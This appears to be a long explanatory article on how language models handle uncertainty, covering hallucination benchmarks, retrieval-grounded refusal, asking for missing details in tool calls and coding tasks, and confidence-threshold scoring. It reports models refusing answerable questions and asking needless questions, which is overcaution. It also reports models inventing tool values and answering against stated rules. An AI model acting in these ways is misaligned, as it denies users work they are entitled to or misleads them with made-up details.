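The clearest comparison of models with and without a cautionary prompt comes from medicine. *Multi-model assurance analysis* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, *Communications Medicine*, 2025) tested six models on 300 simulated patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail as if it were real.

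The researchers ran every case under ordinary settings and again with a prompt that told the model to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. The average hallucination rate, meaning the share of cases in which a model accepted the invented detail, fell from 66% to 44% with the prompt. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models, it fell from 53% to 23%.

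A third run removed chance from the choice of words by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picked the word it rated most probable. If the errors had come mainly from chance, this should have reduced them, but it brought no significant improvement. It seems that elaborating on the false detail was often the model's most probable reply.

These rates measure something different from AA-Omniscience, where a model asked about coal coke only has to recognize that it lacks a number. When a case describes a patient with an invented syndrome, the model has to contradict the person who wrote it, even though a doctor who mentions a syndrome normally has a reason. Some of the errors may come from deference to the user, which a prompt about uncertainty addresses only indirectly.

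Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used a related design with five models and 100 questions about orthodontics. Forty-five of the questions mentioned something that doesn't exist, so any substantive detail a model gave about it was unsupported. They object to a single hallucination rate because it gives a made-up citation the same weight as a made-up treatment protocol, although a clinician would act on them very differently. The 44% has the same problem, because it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors could have harmed a patient.

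### Answers bound to a document

Many businesses don't want a model to answer from memory. Their software searches a collection of documents, gives the model the relevant passages and tells it to answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model should decline when the passages don't contain the answer, even if it learned the answer in training.

In an early test, models often answered after being told to admit ignorance, though those models are now very old. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave models only irrelevant documents and told them to reply, in that case, that they could not answer because the documents contained insufficient information. The best rate of correct refusal, or "negative rejection" as the researchers called it, was 45% in English and about 43% in Chinese, so even the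 best model answered more than half of the questions.

More recent figures look much better at first. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) tested 13 models on 600 customer queries from their employer, Yellow.ai, which sells AI agents to businesses. Each query came with passages from a knowledge base and instructions for a role such as IT support agent, covering tone, format and permitted subjects. Between 3% and 9% of replies contained unsupported information.

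But the passages contained answers to most of the 600 queries, so a model had little need to invent them. Dividing the unsupported replies by all the replies that weren't correct, roughly as in AA-Omniscience, gives a very different rate.

| Model | Correct | Unsupported | Abstained | Unsupported as a share of replies not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking | 82% | 3% | 15% | 17% |
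| o4-mini | 78% | 5% | 16% | 24% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 88% | 3% | 9% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 9% | 7% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87% | 7% | 5% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86% | 8% | 5% | 62% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differ by only one percentage point in the first column. But when GPT-4.1 did not answer correctly, it made up an answer more often than it abstained, while GPT-5 abstained three times out of four. A company that reported only the 7% would leave out this difference.

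Some models also declined too often. GPT-5 answered 88% of the queries correctly, so at most 12% can have been unanswerable, yet o4-mini abstained on 16%. If the grading was right, o4-mini wrongly abstained on at least 4% of the queries, or about 24. Tripathi and colleagues examined its replies and concluded that it overthought and declined many tasks it could easily have done.

The grading may be unreliable because Claude 4 Sonnet judged all the replies, including its own. There is also a discrepancy in the paper's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to the text, turning on thinking lowered its hallucination rate by 1%, but the table shows a fall from 8% to 3%.

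*RefusalBench* (2025) is a harder test because its passages contain deliberate flaws that often make refusal the right response. It scores whether a model notices that it should refuse and whether it identifies why. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy on questions with a single source passage, at 73.0%, but scored 36.1% on tasks with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%. These percentages don't show how often models answered when they should have refused, because a model that correctly refuses can still lose credit for giving the wrong reason.

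GPT-4o refused all but 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it named the right kind of flaw only 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. In a batch of 100 flawed and 100 sound questions, it would refuse about 96 of the flawed ones and at least 60 of the sound ones, so nearly four in ten of its refusals would be mistakes.

Outside knowledge gets into these answers because a model doesn't keep the document separate from what it learned in training. It calculates each next word from all the text in front of it, using connections formed in training. If an employment contract says nothing about notice and a user asks how much an employee must give, "one month" is a likely continuation because that period is common in the other contracts the model was trained on. Nothing in the words themselves shows whether they came from the document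 or from training. For an instruction to use only the contract to work, it has to make "one month" less likely than an admission that the contract doesn't give a notice period.

Often only part of the answer is missing. The contract might give a notice period for managers, and the model might quote that clause but assume it covers everyone. A reader who checks the citation will find the number there. Combining facts from several documents can make the problem worse because it leaves the model more gaps to fill. Tripathi and colleagues suggest that instructions also compete for attention with long passages, but their experiment didn't vary the length to test this.

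### Why a low guessing rate can mislead

The cautionary prompt for the medical cases and the system prompt in AbstentionBench both reduced guessing, but that is an improvement only if the model still answers what it knows. False abstention can even lower the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, which divides wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, it guesses wrongly 20 times and admits ignorance 20 times, so its rate is 20/40, or 50%. Now suppose a sterner prompt makes it decline 40 of the questions it knows but doesn't change its 20 wrong guesses. It now fails to answer 80 questions correctly, so its rate halves to 20/80, or 25%.

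The net score reflects this, falling from 40 to 0 in the example. But a model that declined every question would also score 0, a limitation Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. In November 2025, that score would have put it fourth out of 36.

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. The model has only about a billion parameters and probably reached that rate by declining to answer nearly every question. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is harder to interpret. Argon isn't among the top three for net score, where third place has 46, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Argon may know less than Carbon, or it may withhold answers it knows, and the two published rates aren't enough to tell which.

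An experimenter could test whether the instruction suppresses knowledge as well as guesses by asking Argon the same questions without it and checking whether Argon answers far more of them correctly. Some of the extra correct answers would be lucky guesses, which the instruction is supposed to prevent, so the experimenter would have to ask each question several times. If Argon answers a question correctly every time without the instruction but declines to answer with it, that is very probably a false abstention.

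## Do models ask for missing details when told not to assume them?

A model that has learned more facts needs to guess less often, but this doesn't help when a request is incomplete. Training data doesn't contain the day a particular user wants to hold a meeting or the contents of a private file. The model has to ask the user for the day and open the file.

In one respect, incomplete requests should be easier for a model than factual questions, because it only has to compare what the task needs with what the user has supplied, rather than judge how reliable its memory is. That comparison is almost mechanical when a tool comes with a list of required fields. A bug report has no such list, so a coding agent has to work out which details are missing.

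### How a required field produces an invented value

Suppose a user tells a scheduling assistant, "Book a meeting with Priya about the budget." The developer has told the assistant in the system prompt not to assume values and to ask if anything is missing. The assistant's booking tool requires an attendee, a title and a date.

The model uses the tool by writing a tool call, a short structured message that other software carries out. It could instead write an ordinary reply, such as "What day would you like?" Once it starts a tool call, it copies Priya's name into the first field and writes "Budget" in the second. The third field accepts only a date, so the model can't write "unknown". One date, perhaps tomorrow's, will be more probable than the others, even if the model gives it only a 5% chance of being what the user wants. The calendar software accepts any valid date, so Priya gets an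 invitation for a day the user didn't choose.

The model's last good chance to obey the instruction is therefore before the call begins, and a developer can remove that chance by forcing the model to use a particular tool. In OpenAI's function-calling examples, a system message forbids GPT-5 to make assumptions about function values. When a user wanted the weather in Glasgow "over the next x days", GPT-5 asked how many days. When a user wanted a weather report for Toronto and the code forced a call to the forecast function, it filled in 5 days, though the user hadn't mentioned a number. When the code didn't force a particular function, it answered the Toronto request by calling a current-weather function, which has no field for the number of days. These are single printed runs, not an experiment, but the wording of the ban can't explain the difference because it was the same in every run.

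Forced calls are becoming less common among Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 return an error when a developer tries to force one. Claude Opus 5 still accepts them, but it skips its reasoning and so can't work out that something is missing before it makes the call. For the models that don't accept forced calls, Anthropic recommends a strict mode in which the values must match the field definitions. This prevents a badly formatted date, but the model can still invent a date in the correct format.

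### When nobody orders the model to ask

Most experiments on incomplete requests measure what models do by default. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into several pieces. In one example, a simulated user began by asking how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight. The user waited until later turns to mention how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. The researchers ran more than 200,000 such conversations and single-message controls with 15 models, on tasks that included programming, arithmetic and writing commands for software tools.

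Models scored 39% lower on average when the details came turn by turn than when they got the whole instruction at the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the correct tool command 98% of the time from complete requests and 36% of the time from split ones. Models kept about 95% of their original score when they got all the pieces in one message as a list, so the splitting had not garbled the instructions.

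Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to early assumptions. A model would write a full solution after the first or second message, guessing the missing details. When the real details arrived, it tended to patch that solution instead of starting again, and it could mistake its own guesses for the user's requests. The scoring makes this explanation more convincing, because the researchers marked every attempt and ended the conversation as soon as one was correct. A premature wrong answer could therefore lower the score only through its effect on later turns.

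Forgetting seems to explain only part of the drop. In a follow-up on four of the tasks, the simulated user repeated all the earlier details in every message, and GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 65%, still far below the 93% it reached with complete instructions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

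The experiment doesn't show what the models would have gained by asking. They often asked questions, but the simulated user gave at most one detail per turn, however many the model requested. The researchers also didn't tell the models that the conversation was incomplete or encourage them to ask. They acknowledge that such instructions would probably change the results, but consider them unrealistic because a developer can't know in advance which conversations will be incomplete.

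A test of tool calls comes closer to the meeting example. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) took requests that contained everything a tool required and used a model to remove one required value from 1,062 of them. The correct response was to ask for that value. Models from the open Qwen and xLAM families asked more than half the time, but still often called the tool with an invented value. Llama models mostly called the tool without asking.

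GPT-4o responded appropriately to 61% of a sample of 300 requests, and GPT-4 Turbo to 64%. These figures cover more than missing values, because a third of the requests needed an ordinary tool call and another third had no suitable tool. Size made little difference among the open models. Qwen 2.5 scored 49% with both 3 billion and 72 billion parameters.

Ross and colleagues count every invented value as a hallucination, which is probably too strict, because a required field can have a sensible default, like the temperature unit in OpenAI's weather function. In one of the examples, GPT-5 asked for both the city and the unit in the same reply, though it only needed to ask for the city.

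Coding agents appear to ask even less. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarise 500 descriptions of real problems in Python software projects so vaguely that an agent should not have been able to solve the problems. With no instructions about asking, the agents almost never asked. However, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had also disabled the simulated user in that condition, so the agents could not have received an answer.

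According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude Opus is much more likely than Claude Sonnet to notice a missing required value and ask for it, while Sonnet might infer a reasonable one. An earlier version of the page warned that Anthropic couldn't guarantee this behaviour, particularly with ambiguous prompts and less capable models. Anthropic also warns that its small Haiku models may fill in missing values. It gives no rates, but developers who choose a cheaper model will probably see more invented values.

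### When the instructions tell the model to ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then gave agents either the full description or the vague summary, and one of three instructions about asking questions. The mildest told the agent to ask short, targeted questions if critical details were missing and otherwise to go ahead. The middle one told it to check carefully before starting and to skip questions only when absolutely sure the details were complete. The strongest said that "even minor ambiguities can affect the outcome" and told the agent to always prioritize clarifying questions.

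None of the three instructions literally forbids assumptions, but each requires the agent to ask when something is missing, so an agent that starts work on a vague summary without asking a question violates it. A good agent would ask about every summary and none of the full descriptions.

| Model | Failed to ask about a vague summary (mild / middle / strong) | Asked needlessly about a full description (mild / middle / strong) |
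|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 42% / 18% | 8% / 10% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 9% / 10% | 0% / 24% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 90% / 66% | 0% / 2% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 83% / 94% | 30% / 8% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 9% / 6% | 46% / 95% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

When the wording was stronger, Llama 3.1 asked about almost everything. It followed the instruction in a crude sense but couldn't tell a vague summary from a full description, even though the two looked very different. Claude Sonnet 4 could mostly tell them apart. Under the strongest wording, it asked questions about 82% of the summaries, up from 56%, and asked fewer needless questions. It must have been able to recognise many gaps that it hadn't mentioned under the milder instructions.

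Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three. Yet in another part of the study, where the prompt stated that details were missing and required the agent to ask for them, it asked about six questions per task, more than any other model, though it needed firmer wording than the others. It could therefore write questions, but it may have judged every summary complete, or it may have skipped the instruction whenever the decision was left to it. The researchers recorded only whether it asked, which doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Even more strangely, DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the instructions to ask became stronger.

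The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 may be slightly unfair. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, since agents that didn't ask early rarely did so later. But they also found that the Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and then ask only about what they couldn't find there. An agent still exploring after three turns would count as having failed to ask, even if it asked later.

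In another respect, the test was easier than real work. Reports that are naturally vague usually contain more technical detail, such as an error message or a line of code, than GPT-4o's summaries do, so their gaps are harder to spot.

Asking was worthwhile when details were missing. When Claude Sonnet 4 could question a simulated user who knew the full description, it solved 89% as many problems as it did when it had that description from the start. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached about 80%, but DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 reached only 59% and 54%. Some of this difference came from the questions the models asked. Llama asked questions that produced little information, such as whether there were known workarounds, and DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that the person reporting the problem wouldn't know.

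Some assumptions were also right. In a task about dates with two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder recalled published internet standards, concluded that the existing cut-off year was the problem and wrote a fix that worked. The researchers suspect that such correct assumptions raised its score on the vague summaries. They also mention that models may have seen these public problems in training, so the fix could have come from memory.

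More recent models still have trouble deciding when to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) tested coding agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a limit of five questions per task. Agents that relied on the model's own judgment often missed necessary questions. An older method, ClarifyGPT, has the model write several versions of a program and asks about the points where they behave differently, but it produced many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA*'s own method looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour and drops the rest. With all four models, it gave the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones, so at least some of the failure comes from how agents choose questions rather than from an inability to write them.

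Models that ask for missing details can still ask too vaguely or too late. *ClarEval* (2026) removed the goal or a premise from programming requests, or replaced a precise term with a vague one. For example, an agent told to "organize" a list should find out whether the user wants it sorted and in which order. GPT-5 Coder asked about the order, while weaker models asked inefficiently or made unsafe assumptions. In one conversation, the model didn't ask about the order until the third turn. For tool use, the grading instructions in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) separate agents that ask for every withheld value from those that ask only vaguely and those that call the tool without asking.

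An agent might also get a good answer and then fail to use it. *SWE-Clar* (2026) is designed to detect this. It instructs a coding agent to clarify critical details, such as what inputs the software should accept, with a simulated client before development begins. The agent must then build the software without further guidance. The agent gets one score for its answers to questions about the requirements and another for whether the software passes acceptance tests. An agent that scores high on the first and low on the second obtained the details but didn't build what the client wanted.

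### Conflicting advice from OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers who follow the laboratories' advice may give a model conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* contains a rule for coding agents much like the one in the function-calling examples. A model that is unsure about a file's contents or the code's structure should use its tools to read the files and should "NOT guess or make up an answer".

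OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes a prompt with nearly the opposite effect. It tells the agent never to stop when uncertain and not to ask the human to confirm assumptions, but to "decide what the most reasonable assumption is, proceed with it, and document it". OpenAI repeated this in a short cheatsheet on coding with GPT-5. The guide presents the prompt as an option for developers who want more autonomy and fewer questions. But its advice for making GPT-5 less eager also leaves the model some room to guess. One of those prompts limits the agent to two tool calls and favours a quick answer "even if it might not be fully correct".

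The GPT-4.1 rule and the GPT-5 prompt are mostly compatible. The GPT-4.1 rule concerns facts that the agent can look up, and the GPT-5 prompt also tells the agent to research before it settles on an approach. An agent that reads a file to find the name of a setting follows both. But when only the user has the answer, as with the date of the meeting, the GPT-5 prompt forbids the question that the function-calling examples require.

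The GPT-5 prompt gives "as you can always adjust later" as the reason for its rule, but some actions can't be adjusted later. Elsewhere in the same guide, OpenAI recommends that agents ask the user at a much lower level of uncertainty when using a payment tool than when using a search tool, and at a lower level when deleting files than when searching them. A developer who copied only the prompt would leave out this exception.

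The prompts in OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, tell the agent to "make reasonable, reversible assumptions to carry work forward and state them". The agent should stop to ask only if the scope of the task changes significantly, if it is actually blocked, if the user has to make a decision, or before it does anything irreversible or destructive. OpenAI explains that when the user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation, so developers may need to encourage it to carry on during long tasks.

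Anthropic lets developers choose how Claude handles unclear requests. *Official Claude Prompting*, a newsletter article, quotes two alternative instructions that the company suggests for system prompts. The first tells Claude to infer the most useful likely action when the user's intent is unclear and to proceed with it, "using tools to discover any missing details instead of guessing". The second tells Claude not to change any files without clear instructions and to provide information when the intent is ambiguous. The first is more precise than a blanket ban on guessing because it lets Claude assume what the user wants but not facts it could check.

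Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* also suggests asking Claude to interview the user about anything ambiguous, one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the software's architecture. For developers building agents, Anthropic provides a tool called AskUserQuestion that lets Claude ask the user a question. Claude therefore no longer has to choose between calling a tool and asking for a missing detail.

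### What a question costs

Proceeding on an assumption makes the most sense when the user is away, because an agent that stops to ask a minor question, such as what to name a file, can lose hours waiting for an answer. Cursor, whose coding tool was later involved in the PocketOS deletion, tested GPT-5 before its release. According to OpenAI, Cursor found that the model occasionally stopped to ask for clarification, which created unnecessary friction in longer tasks. To fix this, Cursor told the model that its edits would appear as proposals, which the user could reject, and that it should almost never ask whether to go ahead with a plan. That instruction is sensible for edits that wait for approval but would be reckless for commands that take effect immediately.

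The user can often answer a question in seconds, which can save the agent from working for an hour on a wrong assumption. Conversations simulated by Laban and colleagues suggest that a wrong assumption also becomes harder to notice once other work depends on it. A list of assumptions at the end helps only if the user reads it.

A simple rule weighs the two. Let w be the chance that the assumption is wrong, L the time lost if it is, and c the time a question costs. The agent should ask when

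w × L > c.

Suppose asking a question takes two minutes. If the agent has a 40% chance of picking a file name the user dislikes, and renaming the file takes one minute, the expected loss is 0.4 minutes and the agent should go ahead. If it has a 90% chance of picking the wrong day for Priya's meeting, and rescheduling takes ten minutes, the expected loss is nine minutes and it should ask. If there is a 1% chance that a folder it is about to delete contains someone's only copy of two days' work, or 960 working minutes, the expected loss is 9.6 minutes and it should also ask.

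The rule fails if the agent's estimate of w is poor. An overconfident agent that puts w at 0.1% instead of 1% calculates an expected loss of just under one minute and deletes the folder. OpenAI's current advice partly avoids this problem, because an agent that always stops before an irreversible action doesn't need to know how likely it is to be wrong, though it still needs to know which actions are irreversible.

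The share of questions that are needless also rises when most requests are complete. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks lack an important detail. At the rates Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured with the middle instruction, Claude Sonnet 3.5 would ask about 18 of those 20, but also about 19 of the 80 complete tasks. About half of its questions would be needless, and users might well start to ignore them. With the strongest instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 would ask about 16 of the incomplete tasks and only two or three of the complete ones.

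Training a model to ask can have a similar side effect. When Ross and colleagues added examples of follow-up questions and refusals to a small model's training, its score on their test rose from 48% to 68%. But its score on a standard test of ordinary tool calls fell from 58% to 52%, because it had become less likely to use tools even when it had all the details it needed. A different training method, which showed the model a better and a worse response to each request, reduced the drop to 4 points and eliminated it in a larger model.

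A user who writes "don't assume anything" has indicated that they would rather answer a question than correct a mistake. But the developer may have given the model contrary instructions, which the user usually can't see. If the system prompt contains the GPT-5 text, the agent has been told not to ask for the date of Priya's meeting and not to stop before the task is complete, and the user has told it not to assume a date. It can't obey all three instructions unless it can find the date somewhere, such as in an earlier email. If it invents a date, that would be poor evidence that the model can't follow a ban on assumptions.

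Newer tools make this conflict less frequent. Normally an agent has to wait for a tool's result, but OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes calls that let the agent keep working while they run. *Using GPT-6.2* applies this to questions for the user. The assistant could ask which day suits the user, draft the agenda and collect the budget figures while it waits, and send Priya's invitation only after the user answers.

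## Can models follow a rule about how sure they must be?

An agent can weigh the trouble of asking a question against the harm of a mistake only if it can estimate how likely it is to be wrong and then acts on that estimate. Factual questions are a cleaner test of both abilities, because an experimenter can state exactly how sure the model must be before it answers and then check its answers.

The experimenter can also ask the same model the same questions with the confidence threshold set at 50%, 75% and 90%, a test that a blanket ban on guessing doesn't allow. The model has the same knowledge each time, so any change in which questions it answers should come from the threshold. As the threshold rises, a model that follows the rule will answer the same number of questions or fewer, and it will never answer a question at 90% that it declined at 50%.

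### The scoring rule

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues deducted points for errors. Their 2026 article rewards abstention instead, because they consider those incentives simpler to understand. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t (the correctness threshold), and an error earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, then

expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

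score for abstaining = t.

Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives back the penalty version, in which a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1 − t). Neither step changes which choice has the higher expected score, so the two versions reward the same behaviour.

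Suppose t is 0.75 and a model is 60% sure of its answer. On the first scale, answering scores 0.60 on average and abstaining scores 0.75, so answering loses 0.15 on average. On the penalty scale, an error loses 3 points, so the expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, compared with 0 for abstaining. This loss is four times as large only because the second scale multiplies differences by 1/(1 − 0.75). At t = 0.9 the multiplier is 10, so scores at high thresholds can make the underlying mistakes look worse than they are.

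The prompt tells the model to "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and adds that an abstention counts as 75% correct, so the model can follow the rule without any of this algebra. At t = 0, the prompt tells the model never to abstain and to make its best guess.

### Four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which have since been replaced. They first asked the questions without mentioning scores, then with the rule at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. But at 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero on the penalty scale, which is worse than they would have scored by never answering.

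| Model | t = 0.5, rule unstated / stated | t = 0.75, unstated / stated | t = 0.9, unstated / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 / 0.46 | −0.1 / −0.05 | −1.8 / −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 / 0.18 | −0.8 / −0.31 | −3.5 / −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 / 0.22 | −0.9 / −0.17 | −3.7 / −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 / 0.14 | −0.5 / −0.20 | −2.3 / −1.01 |

The stated scores at the two higher thresholds are the ones Moon quotes from the article. The unstated scores at those thresholds are calculated from each model's shares of right and wrong answers when the prompt didn't mention scoring. They show what the model would have scored by ignoring the rule.

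GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 clearly responded to the rule, which removed more than half of each model's loss at a threshold of 0.9. Gemini 3 Pro, which could answer the most questions correctly, changed much less.

All four still answered far too often. At t = 0.9, one wrong answer cancels nine correct ones, so Claude Opus 4.5's score of −1.01 means it was right on at most 80% of the questions it answered. Gemini 3 Pro was right on at most 75%. A model that had accurate confidence estimates and followed the rule would have been right on more than 90%. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or applied too low a cut-off.

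The same article shows how readily a model obeys an instruction that doesn't require it to judge its own certainty. With no rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions and answered 16% correctly. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it declined only 1.5%. It answered about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about 6 more right, so the questions it had been declining were mostly ones it would have got wrong.

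### Points instead of a percentage

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, told models how many points they would gain or lose and left them to work out the threshold. If a correct answer earns g points and a mistake costs l, and refusing earns nothing, answering pays when

p > l/(g + l).

With a gain of 1 for a right answer and a loss of 8 for a wrong one, answering is worthwhile only if the model is at least 89% sure. Swapping the gain and loss lowers that threshold to 11%, so even a random pick was worth making, since every question had four options and a guess had a 25% chance of being right.

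The researchers tested six models from 2024, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on questions from medical licensing exams, MMLU (a broad academic test) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Under the most extreme scoring rule, a correct answer earned nothing and a mistake lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice. On GPQA, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. They also refused some questions when mistakes had no penalty, even though they had no reason to refuse.

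These models could do the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues replaced the science question with a pure gamble on which of four boxes to choose, with the same odds, and worded it 100 different ways. The models now refused 93% to 99% of the time when they could only lose. The researchers concluded that the models could weigh the points on their own but had trouble combining that with answering a question and estimating their confidence.

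To test this, they prompted the models separately for each skill and passed each result on to the next prompt. On GPQA, with 1 point gained for a right answer and 8 lost for a wrong one, the six models averaged −3.66 when they weren't told the scoring, −3.47 when they were, and −1.31 with separate prompts. GPT-4o's score rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the three skills as steps in a single prompt gave no consistent improvement.

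Separate prompts also made models refuse when they should have answered. When a correct answer gained 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, the average GPQA score fell from 0.40 to 0.36, and GPT-4o-mini's score on the medical questions fell from 0.77 to 0.68. Part of the improvement at high stakes may therefore have come from a general reluctance to answer, which would help there whether or not a model had weighed the gain against the loss. In one printed reply, for example, the model put its confidence at 95% but decided that a penalty of 8 points made answering too risky, although the expected score from answering was 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = +0.55.

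### Decisions that contradict the model's stated confidence

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, recorded models' stated confidence and whether they answered. Each prompt in their test, RiskEval, includes a penalty for wrong answers, which ranges from 0 to 100 points, while a correct answer earns 1 point. To justify answering, a model must be at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10 and 99% sure when it is 100.

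Across three sets of questions, the models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. The results below are for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The third column shows how often a model answered or abstained as its own stated confidence called for. The last column shows the score it would have had if the researchers had enforced this every time. Wang and colleagues adjusted the scores for the size of the penalty, and a model that never answers still scores 0.

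| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched it | Own score | Score if enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |

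GPT-5-nano is the clearest case of a model not acting on its own confidence estimate. The rule required at least 91% certainty, and the model reported 51% on average but usually answered anyway. Adding an explicit instruction to use this confidence when deciding whether to answer hardly changed behaviour.

Wang and colleagues describe models that can estimate their uncertainty but don't act on it. Their figures suggest that overconfidence is another major problem on this test. All ten models still scored below zero when the researchers enforced the rule, because they reported far too much confidence. GPT-4.1-mini reported 91% confidence on average, and its calibration error (the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy) was 84 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best match between confidence and decisions, mostly because it reported such high confidence that answering often looked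 justified. It had the worst score of the ten when the researchers enforced the rule.

The comparison also depends on a model's reported confidence matching its real estimate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal probability might fit its decisions better than the number it writes. If GPT-5-nano writes 51% only because it often writes that number, and something in its computation corresponds to 95%, then its decision to answer was consistent with the rule at a penalty of 10, and its report was wrong.

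### Naming the reply works better than raising the number

Moon tested each condition for following the rule separately, using the exact wording from the article by Kalai and colleagues. The tests mainly used four small open models, OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their developers have published versions from successive stages of post-training, so Moon tested three versions of each model, 12 in all. The 1,000 short factual questions came from two standard sets, TriviaQA and PopQA.

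At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 models scored below zero, from −1.08 to −0.23. The three versions of OLMo 3 abstained on 48% to 70% of the questions, while those of Tulu 3 abstained on 5% or 6%. When Moon told the models never to abstain, they answered 35% to 61% of the questions correctly, so they had correct answers to select from.

Moon then reworded the instruction on half of the questions.

| Instruction | Average abstention |
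|---|---|
| The 75% rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
| The 75% rule as Kalai and colleagues word it | 20% |
| The same threshold expressed as a 3-point penalty | 24% |
| The same threshold, with "I don't know" as the reply to give below it | 35% |
| "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'", with no number | 55% |
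| The 75% rule, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

An ordinary permission to admit ignorance raised abstention far more than a precise threshold did. The "I abstain" line had the largest effect, raising abstention from 4% to 54% even without a threshold. The line names a way to abstain and rules out any other kind of reply. A request for brevity lowered abstention, however, so the increase probably came from naming a way to abstain.

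With the "I abstain" line in place, raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect, lowering average abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without that line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

With the "I abstain" line, abstention was already 93% at a threshold of 0.5, which left little room for it to rise. Without the line it had plenty of room, but it didn't rise then either. Moon also tested eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In four of them, the line produced abstention rates between 38% and 66%, and raising the threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points.

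A flat rate near 93% could also come from a model that follows the rule but gives nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. Such a model should decline nearly everything at every threshold. Moon accepts that this explanation fits most of the decisions made with the "I abstain" line. But such a model would be badly underconfident. When Moon applied a cut-off from outside, using the models' own corrected self-assessments, 46% of the same questions were answered at a threshold of 0.5, and 71% of those answers were right.

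### Reversed decisions

Underconfidence can't explain a second pattern, in which a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 but answers the same question at 0.9. No single estimate of its chance of being right fits both decisions, because declining implies an estimate of 50% or less and answering implies one above 90%.

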